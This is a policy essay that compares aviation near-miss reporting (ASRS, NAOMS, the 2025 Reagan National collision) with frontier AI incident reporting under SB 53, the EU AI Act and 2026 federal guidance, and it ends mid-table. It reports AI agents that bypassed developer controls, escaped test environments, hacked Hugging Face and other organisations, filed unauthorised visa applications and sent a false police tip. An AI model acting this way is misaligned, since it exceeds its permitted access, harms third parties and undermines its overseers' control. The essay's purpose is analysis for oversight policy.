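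Michal Tamuz, who studied how organisations learn from near misses, found that the number of reports in voluntary systems rises and falls with the perceived rewards for filing them (Tamuz 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*). She contrasts these systems with the computers that the FAA installed in control centres by 1986 to detect aircraft flying too close together. The computers gave more reliable counts but were less useful for finding out why the errors happened. They also gave pilots another reason to file with NASA, because pilots could no longer hope that an error would go unnoticed.

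Tamuz describes three kinds of ASRS report. The first is only a few terse lines about a violation, such as a wrong altitude, and seems to serve only to protect the pilot. The second also involves a violation but explains in detail how it could have led to an accident. The third describes a hazard without mentioning any violation, so the pilot gains nothing from the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with infractions, so immunity cannot be the only reason people write to NASA, though it probably brings in many of the other reports.

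Controllers' share of reports has also fallen, from 44.5 percent of the first 14,000 or so to 3 percent in February 2026. They filed 266 reports that month, and at that rate would file about 3,200 a year, somewhat more than in the late 1970s. Pilots' reports grew roughly thirtyfold over the same period. Some of that growth may come from airlines forwarding copies of reports, so it does not reliably show how much pilots trust NASA.

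Air traffic controllers also seem willing to confide in a programme that is not independent of their employer and regulator, if they believe its promise of protection. Most civilian controllers work for the FAA, which created a separate protected programme for them called the Air Traffic Safety Action Program. ASRS began processing copies of its reports in November 2009. Rosenkrans (2012) writes in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that controllers filed far more reports under the new programme than before, and that ASRS officials found them more candid and detailed.

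The official review of ASRS in June 1979 was favourable. An advisory subcommittee judged 97 percent of the reports relevant to safety, and about 70 percent dealt with human error, which pilots often hid from everyone else. The subcommittee concluded that ASRS had achieved its goal of increasing the flow of safety information, but had not yet significantly changed how aviation organisations worked. The FAA was much less impressed. Bond said that his regional directors all thought ASRS had produced no significant useful data that the agency did not already have, and that much of the data was unverified and nearly a year old.

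Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The subcommittee's chairman also led a business aviation association whose members benefited from immunity, and Bond wanted to restore his agency's power to punish violations. But the subcommittee's finding that ASRS had changed little is more persuasive because it came from supporters.

Other industries have copied the model, though this is stronger evidence that it is well regarded than that it prevents accidents. NASA runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railways with the Federal Railroad Administration. In 2000 it also agreed to build a similar system for hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, where a federal law protects the reports from lawyers seeking evidence. A group of doctors' offices in Denver lacked that protection, so the designers of its reporting system had to make sure that nobody could use a serial number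 or computer identifier to link a report to a particular medical error. A regulator's promise of leniency would still leave doctors in private practice, like companies, with much of their legal risk.

### Safety changes credited to ASRS

The system's clearest successes are small local fixes. In the late 1970s a controller told a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet at his discretion. The pilot grew worried and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and reported the incident. The danger was much like the one that had killed the people on TWA 514, but this time the warning reached the FAA. NASA already had a similar report, so it alerted the agency, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

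A more recent alert concerned a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors were dazzling pilots. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints declined. In 2023 Los Angeles International Airport responded to another alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked a closed area of pavement. NASA can trace these changes from a report to an alert to a reply. In the system's first quarter of operation, recipients answered 108 of its 130 alerts and were taking action on 70. But some replies show that the recipient already knew about the problem, and a promised fix may not have been made.

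NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, crew resource management, and the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. The sterile cockpit rule bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight, and Tamuz links it to ASRS reports about ordinary distractions such as drinking coffee. Crew resource management trains crews to communicate and share decisions. ASRS was one of several influences on these changes, and it is hard to say which would have happened without it.

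AOPA says that ASRS helped reveal the need for controllers to state an altitude before clearing an aircraft for its approach, but the FAA lists the introduction of altitude restrictions among its responses to the TWA crash. Both accounts could be right, since ASRS reports may have refined a change that the crash had already prompted. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

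ASRS can also identify a danger without preventing accidents. Analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this information did not reach the right decision-makers at the FAA, which took no corrective action until the turbulence had contributed to several accidents. NASA can send a warning, but it has no authority to make the FAA act and does not monitor whether anyone has fixed the problem.

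## What confidential aviation data leaves the public unable to see

Anyone can search the published ASRS reports, but they don't show how often a hazard occurs or whether it is becoming more common. Reporting is voluntary, and people's reasons for doing it vary. A pilot who has broken a rule may want the FAA's waiver, while a mechanic who notices a hazard has less to gain. The FAA also says that some people in aviation don't know the system exists, and warns that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

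Publicity also affects how many reports are filed. In 2006 an airliner crashed in Kentucky after its pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The ASRS director told GAO, Congress's audit office, that reports of wrong-runway use spiked after the crash (*Aviation Safety*, 2009). The mistake had not necessarily become more common. The amount of flying matters too. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

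NASA fully processes only a minority of reports, so the public database also reflects what its analysts choose to study. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. These limits matter a great deal when officials have to decide which of several known hazards is worst or whether a new procedure has worked, but not much for a misprinted chart, because one report is enough to get it corrected.

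### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA tried to fill this gap with a survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), which it began planning in 1997. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of pilots and asked how much they had flown recently and how many times they had experienced events such as bird strikes, engine failures and near collisions. The answers supplied both a count of events and the denominator that ASRS lacks, the amount of flying.

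The contractor, Battelle, interviewed about 25,000 airline pilots and 5,000 general aviation pilots between April 2001 and December 2004. The planners wanted at least 8,000 interviews a year from each group, enough to detect a 10 percent change in how often an event occurred. They also meant to survey controllers, mechanics and cabin crew but never did. NASA had spent $11.23 million on the project by 2007, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Final Memorandum on the Review of the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2008).

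The early results suggested that some events were more common than other databases showed. Battelle estimated that about 909 flights a year landed without tower clearance, while ASRS had recorded 530 such landings in the previous year. One would expect that gap if many pilots don't report, but the FAA took the high rates as a reason to distrust the survey.

In August 2003, officials from the two agencies agreed not to release any results until working groups from government and industry had reviewed them. The groups met twice and never saw the raw data. They disbanded without agreeing on whether the survey was valid, so NASA did not publish the results.

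The Associated Press (AP) spent 14 months seeking the data under FOIA. NASA refused, partly because release might damage "public confidence in, and the commercial welfare of," airlines and other companies that employed the pilots it had surveyed. The AP reported the refusal on October 22, 2007, and a House committee held a hearing nine days later. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, told the committee that the reason NASA had given was "the wrong thing to have said", according to Insurance Journal's *Under Pressure, NASA Vows to Reveal U.S. Aviation Safety Problems* (2007). He promised to release everything that NASA legally could.

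Griffin said NASA had relied on Exemption 4 and the lenient rule it then applied to volunteered commercial information. The hearing record, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Aviation Safety* (2008), suggests this argument was weak. The committee's staff could not find anyone at NASA or Battelle who could identify the commercially sensitive information. NASA also had no record of anyone in the industry objecting to release.

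NASA's better argument was that it needed to protect the pilots. Battelle had deleted their names within 24 hours of each interview, but Griffin worried that a knowledgeable reader might still link an event to a person. Unlike people who report to ASRS, these pilots had received no immunity in return for their interviews. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main airline pilots' union, opposed releasing the raw data but wanted them analysed.

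Some critics thought the survey's data were wrong. Tom Feeney, a Republican on the committee, said the rates for events such as engine failures "bore no relationship with reality". Griffin also questioned the method, because engine failures are already carefully documented and a survey should not find many more.

NASA posted a redacted version of the data on December 31, 2007, without any analysis. After the AP's story, it had told the project's managers not to analyse the data or write a report, because a report could not pass internal review by the end of the year. The inspector general later urged NASA to publish a detailed analysis, but NASA declined and said it would first have outside experts assess the survey's methods.

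### Were the survey data sound?

GAO and the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, both reviewed the survey in 2009. GAO's review was the more favourable. It found that NASA had planned and designed the survey in line with accepted principles, and called it a successful proof of concept. It also identified problems that would complicate any analysis. For instance, several pilots might report the same event, and for the first year or so interviewers had asked different pilots to recall different lengths of time.

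The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) was much more critical of the data themselves. Many of the numbers pilots gave for events, flights and hours were implausibly large, and pilots often rounded their answers. The sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft and too few who flew small ones. Analysts could not link an event to the type of aircraft involved. The council advised against using the public data to calculate rates or trends.

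NASA's redactions made these problems worse. The agency grouped the interviews by year, so nobody could look for seasonal patterns or compare the months before and after a new procedure. It also replaced exact flying hours with ranges, which made the denominators less precise. Even the council had to use this version because it did not have access to the original data.

The doubts about the survey were therefore reasonable, but they were a poor reason to keep its data private. The council found no evidence that the project team had analysed the early data to catch errors and improve the method. If outside statisticians had seen the first year's answers in 2002, they could have pointed out the implausible numbers while more than two years of interviews remained. NASA also had an alternative to full publication. GAO noted that other agencies had found ways to give suitable researchers access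 to sensitive data.

### Airline data and the law that protects them

FAA officials told Congress that they would rather combine existing databases than continue the survey. The system they were building, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), brings together government records and information from airlines' own safety programmes. Two of those programmes matter most here:

- In Flight Operational Quality Assurance, an airline routinely collects data from its aircraft's flight recorders, looks for trends and makes its analyses available for FAA inspection. The recorders show precisely what an aircraft did, but not what the crew were thinking.
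- In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees of participating airlines and large repair companies voluntarily report safety problems. These reports can explain why something happened.

An airline that takes part in ASIAS can see more than the public can, but not everything. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, received information from ASIAS about collision warnings on its flights. It did not have access to the FAA's radar-based records of how close aircraft had come to each other.

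A federal law separate from Exemption 4 protects safety information that companies volunteer to the FAA. The law, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (49 USC 40123), overrides other disclosure laws. It bars the FAA from releasing the information if the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety duties. The ban also covers anyone who receives the information from the FAA.

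The FAA applies the statute through Part 193 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Once the agency issues an order designating a type of information as protected, as it has for ASAP reports, it will not release that information under FOIA, though it may share it with other agencies that have safety or security duties. A journalist can't get the reports by showing that disclosure would do no commercial harm.

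However, Part 193 protects only the copy of information that someone volunteered. It doesn't apply to the same facts if the FAA learns them another way. For example, it may protect an airline's report that one of its jets flew too close to a helicopter, but it doesn't protect the FAA's own radar record of the event.

Airlines and unions have a reasonable case for this protection. When the FAA issued the rule, it described reluctance to share information as an obstacle to expanding the voluntary programmes. Pilots may worry that a recording of every flight will be used against them. Publishing the number of reports from each airline could also make an airline that encourages reporting look more dangerous than one that discourages it.

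These arguments are strongest for individual reports and for data that identify an airline. They are weaker for industry-wide totals, and they don't apply to radar records, which the government can collect without anyone's cooperation.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

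The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter over the river's eastern shore, at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), which shows how much evidence of the danger existed before the crash.

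| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports, 2020 to 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | About 1.5 |
| FAA radar data, 2018 to 2025 | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 500 feet of each other on two helicopter routes | 5.6 |
| Receivers on the ground, 2023 to 2025 | Automatic warnings telling pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 15 |
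| FAA radar data, 2018 to 2025 | Aeroplanes and helicopters within 1,000 feet of each other on the same two routes | 65.6 |
| FAA risk-detection system, 2021 to 2024 | Aeroplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The sources define an encounter differently, and not every encounter was a near miss. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other traffic by sight, so aircraft often passed close to each other with permission. But the radar data show a regular pattern that the pilots' reports alone could not show. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, also reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that 49 percent of helicopters on the route had exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

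### Why nobody acted on the data

The FAA had most of this information but did not use it well. Before the crash, it had not used its radar data to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high. Its automatic risk-detection system produced 874 preliminary reports of potentially dangerous events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff classified none as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. Homendy said the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, not how likely a collision was. They did not normally look for voluntary reports of the same events.

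Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without these figures. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and it also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, saying the term applied to ground movements. Homendy blamed "entire organizations" for failing "to evaluate and act on readily available data", as quoted in Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026).

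Other organisations knew less. PSA reviewed its pilots' reports and the warnings on its aircraft, often months after the events, and did not identify a heightened risk of collision. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off warnings in airliners. When one found out, it changed its procedures. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, and its own reporting system contained no reports of near misses around the airport.

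The FAA failed mainly in its analysis, since it could have acted without publishing anything. Publication would not necessarily have helped the Army either, because the Army did not routinely use the safety information the FAA already published. ASRS also held reports of close calls near the airport, but such reports had not led anyone to fix the route.

But the FAA's failure to publish the radar data removed a possible check on its judgement. PSA could not compare its pilots' reports with the number of close encounters. Journalists and members of Congress could read individual accounts of close calls in ASRS, but could not have learned that aircraft came within 500 feet of each other more than once a week. Controllers could have used that figure to challenge the FAA's refusal to move the route. Nobody can know whether publishing the figure would have prevented the crash, but the FAA could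 have published it without breaking the promise of confidentiality to pilots.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of such encounters and their locations. Without a standard definition, it is hard to compare airports or follow changes over time, and the NTSB received conflicting estimates during its investigation. The FAA could build the database from position data without releasing anyone's confidential report.

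To improve analysis, the board asked the FAA to tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in near collisions or trigger warnings. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data from its helicopters. It also called for the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how the FAA's air traffic organisation manages safety and shares data with outside groups, and publish the results.

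## What frontier AI developers report today and who sees it

The FAA had its own radar record of the close encounters near Washington. Governments have no equivalent for AI models, so they depend mostly on what frontier AI developers tell them.

The US government first tried to require regular reports in October 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest models to describe their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect. Both the order and the proposed rule based the reporting requirement on a model's size, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and only the government would have seen the reports.

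Newer laws also require developers to report when something does go wrong.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or the police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Anonymised totals once a year, from 2027 |
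| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025 | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine release |

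Illinois has a similar framework inspired by California's, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice.

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
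- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" means that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Three of the four categories require actual harm and only the last covers a warning sign, whereas almost all reports to ASRS describe warning signs.

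The report can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. A drug company, by contrast, must investigate a serious, unexpected event and send new information within 15 days.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Companies can use a model in their own research for months before releasing it, and outsiders have almost no other way to learn about the risks of that use.

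The public can't read any of these submissions. SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, and New York exempts its incident reports. Under FOIA, an agency that withholds a record generally has to explain what harm it foresees from releasing it, but California's exemption covers all of these reports and summaries in advance. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

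Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Its annual report will cover only the incidents it has reviewed and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The office may also let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's reporting rules, if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. The federal document does not have to require any report to California, so if developers took this option, the state's annual totals could fall without any drop in incidents.

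### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU has no equivalent of California's billion-dollar minimum for property damage, but harm still has to occur.

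The Act gives no fixed number of days. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to send a first report within these limits:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

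They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports should give the AI Office a much fuller account than California's short form would.

Outsiders don't receive that account. Article 78 obliges officials to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they obtain under the Act, and Article 55 applies this duty to incident reports. Someone could still request a report under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Court of Justice has let the EMA release drug companies' trial reports under that law, but it did not rule that every regulator must do the same.

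### What developers have to publish themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation.

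Under the EU code, the AI Office gets a company's full framework and a detailed report on each model. The company publishes summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them.

Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can compare a company's promises with what it has published. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its latest releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This is an accusation, and California would have to decide whether OpenAI broke the law. But the group could make it without access to OpenAI's files, much as the Oxford researchers can list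 overdue trials. Outsiders can't check incident reports this way, because they don't know which incidents a developer has discovered.

### The federal demand of October 2026

In a September Reuters article, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. A publicly listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may not have to report it under any of these rules.

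In October the White House tried to close this gap with an announcement. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website when it was supposed to fill in a practice form. None of the applications went through, and the department said its systems were not compromised.

The next day the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the demand. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted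 in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But its statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

The task force also issued its demand before there was a procedure for meeting it. Days later, at its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House demand leaves companies a great deal of room to decide what counts as an incident and whom to tell, whereas the FDA's rule for drug makers specifies the form, the recipient and the deadline.

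### The October guidance and its definition of a near miss

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published much more precise definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools.

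The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the attacker's instructions as the main cause, so the event isn't primarily a control incident.

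A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This threshold is lower than aviation's. Many events that the guidance calls incidents would count only as near misses in aviation, and a control near-miss comes a stage earlier, when an operator's safeguards almost failed.

The last three practices ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It also asks companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root causes and write reports afterwards. A company that did all this would produce something closer to an accident investigation than to California's plain statement.

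NSA and the other agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the practices, but this may not lead them to report much bad news. The system is also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists sharing incident information among the agency's areas for future work. NIST's slides from the workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish a formal notice to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. The state laws mainly provide for formal notices, while the October guidance encourages some continuous exchange, including with the public.

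A guidance document can't exempt reports from FOIA, so anyone could request them from the agencies. Developers could probably still keep most of the contents secret under Exemption 4. If the agencies announced that they would publish the reports, developers could decide not to send any.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. The incident was the first major test of the reporting laws then in force, and the public learned nothing about it through those laws.

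*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. Under SB 53, a break-in at a technology company falls outside the first three categories of reportable incident unless it injures someone or causes catastrophic damage.

The fourth category is harder to rule out. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls, but under the law an incident qualifies only if the model also deceived its developer and the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Getting past a control does not always involve deception, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about how much one breach shows about the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. California learned of this one because it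 was already in the news, but the state may never learn of an incident that the developer decides does not qualify.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request was not necessarily against the company's interests, because large developers can meet reporting rules more easily than small ones can.

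GovAI reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach. The difference fits the wording of the two laws, since the EU counts serious harm to property and its code of practice specifically mentions cyberattacks. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry, and the confidentiality article protects sensitive parts of the notification. A security engineer at another AI company would have had to rely on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish.

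GovAI says that limited, voluntary investigations of this incident and some others identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Among other changes, it recommends that governments require reports of near misses.

The breach would almost certainly have counted as a control incident under the definitions in the October guidance, because agents compromised the limits their operator had set. The federal agencies published those definitions about three months too late for this case, and OpenAI would have been free to ignore them.

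More information may now emerge in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The state's lawyers can demand records that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to submit, though a settlement could keep many of them private.

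The lawsuit also shows why a developer might hesitate to disclose the next incident. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. In this case, silence might not have protected OpenAI for long, because another company had been breached and could have announced it. A developer can more easily stay quiet about an incident that affected only its own systems.

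### How late the voluntary disclosures were

Anthropic published a report on October 9 about unintended actions by its models, including the visa applications. The model had submitted one in May and the other 19 in August, so the State Department heard about the May application roughly five months later.

The report also covered a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the problem in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident.

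Most of that delay passed before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. California's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with the same timetable could meet the deadline even though the people affected waited more than two months. New York's 72 hours start even later, once the developer has determined that a safety incident occurred. A short deadline therefore does little if a company does not monitor its agents closely, and such a company will also find fewer incidents to report.

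Anthropic did not name the systems its models had used, but according to Aydogan, a State Department official gave the number of applications, the months and the type of visa. Removing names offers limited protection when the other party to an incident can disclose details itself, and here that party's account was more informative than Anthropic's on several points.

Other developers had incidents over the same period. Merken and Scarcella report that Anthropic had earlier said some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that outside researchers found further incidents that they linked to OpenAI's agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, a CyberScoop article (Johnson, 2026), lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models left their test environments and hacked real organisations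 or websites. Many of the developers' researchers told Johnson or others that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

### What an outside forecaster can work out

Someone who wants to predict how often AI agents will break into outside organisations in 2027 can learn from the public record that this has happened at several leading developers, so the cause is unlikely to be a single company's carelessness. The record also gives a few examples of how long detection and disclosure can take.

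The forecaster can't turn these examples into a rate. The disclosed incidents are an unknown share of the total, and a very small one if the researchers' guess of hundreds or thousands is right. The forecaster also lacks a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out with internet access, which no law requires developers to publish.

Trends are also hard to measure. Someone who counted Anthropic's disclosures at the end of August would have missed the visa applications and the false tip, although all of them had probably already happened. Recent months will usually look safer than they were, because companies have not yet found or disclosed every incident. Disclosures could also rise after a scandal simply because developers start searching their old records, just as reports of pilots using the wrong runway rose after the Kentucky crash.

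California's first annual report, due in 2027, will provide an official total, but the forecaster could easily misread it. The state has already said that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold for mandatory reports. If every developer applies the law the same way, the total could be zero for a year in which agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems. If the total is one or two, journalists might identify the anonymous developers by comparing the state's description with incidents they already know about. To prevent this, the office might have to remove the details that would make the report useful.

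## Applying trial registration rules to AI safety tests

Unlike incidents, safety tests are planned, so a frontier AI developer knows before a test begins which model it will test and what result would worry it. The developer could publicly register both beforehand, as a drug company does for a trial, so that outsiders could notice if the results were never published. California's SB 53 does not require developers to register a test before running it.

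### What developers leave out now

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document released with a new model. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers gave very little information about why the developer had chosen its tests or whether it had run others that it did not report. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 survey of safety reporting, found that companies rarely published results from both before and after they added safeguards. Both results matter because a model with safeguards may score badly on a dangerous task by refusing to answer, even if it is capable of doing it.

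Outsiders often can't repeat the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests used on many models. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside group reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the outside groups supplied about 17 percent of them. Independent checks were also rare, since only one party reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs.

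None of this shows that developers hide alarming safety results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have sometimes tuned several versions of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but describe similar behaviour in safety testing as a future possibility. Outsiders can't check whether developers are hiding results, because AI tests have no equivalent of the FDA's separate record of antidepressant trials.

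A developer could also mislead readers without hiding a test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined how scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work in several steps, affects measured safety. It found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect.

### One entry, from plan to result

Existing proposals cover most of what a registry entry would need. Under Carro and colleagues' protocol, an evaluator files a time-stamped plan before collecting data and later explains any departures from it. McCaslin and colleagues' standard has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, and calls for reporting whether the developer chose its threshold before or after the test. The example below combines the two. The developer and dates are invented, and the scores come from an illustration in the standard.

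On March 2 a developer registers a test of whether its new model can solve laboratory problems at an expert level, a skill that might help someone make a biological weapon. The entry identifies the exact version of the model and the safeguards that will be active. The model will take the full test ten times, and the main measure is its average score. An average below 60 percent will count as strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a higher average will lead to further tests. The result is due 30 days after the last run or on the day the model is released, whichever comes first.

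The model averages 47.3 percent, with a best run of 68.8 percent, and the developer posts both figures. The developer can fairly report that the model stayed below the 60 percent threshold on average, and readers can see that at least one run exceeded it. In the same illustration, the average rises to 52.6 percent with extra scaffolding, and to 63.7 percent when the model also gets more computing resources and the tester keeps the best of five attempts. The developer must therefore also register the test conditions, since they alone can move the result across the threshold.

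| Field | What the developer enters | Selective reporting it would expose |
|---|---|---|
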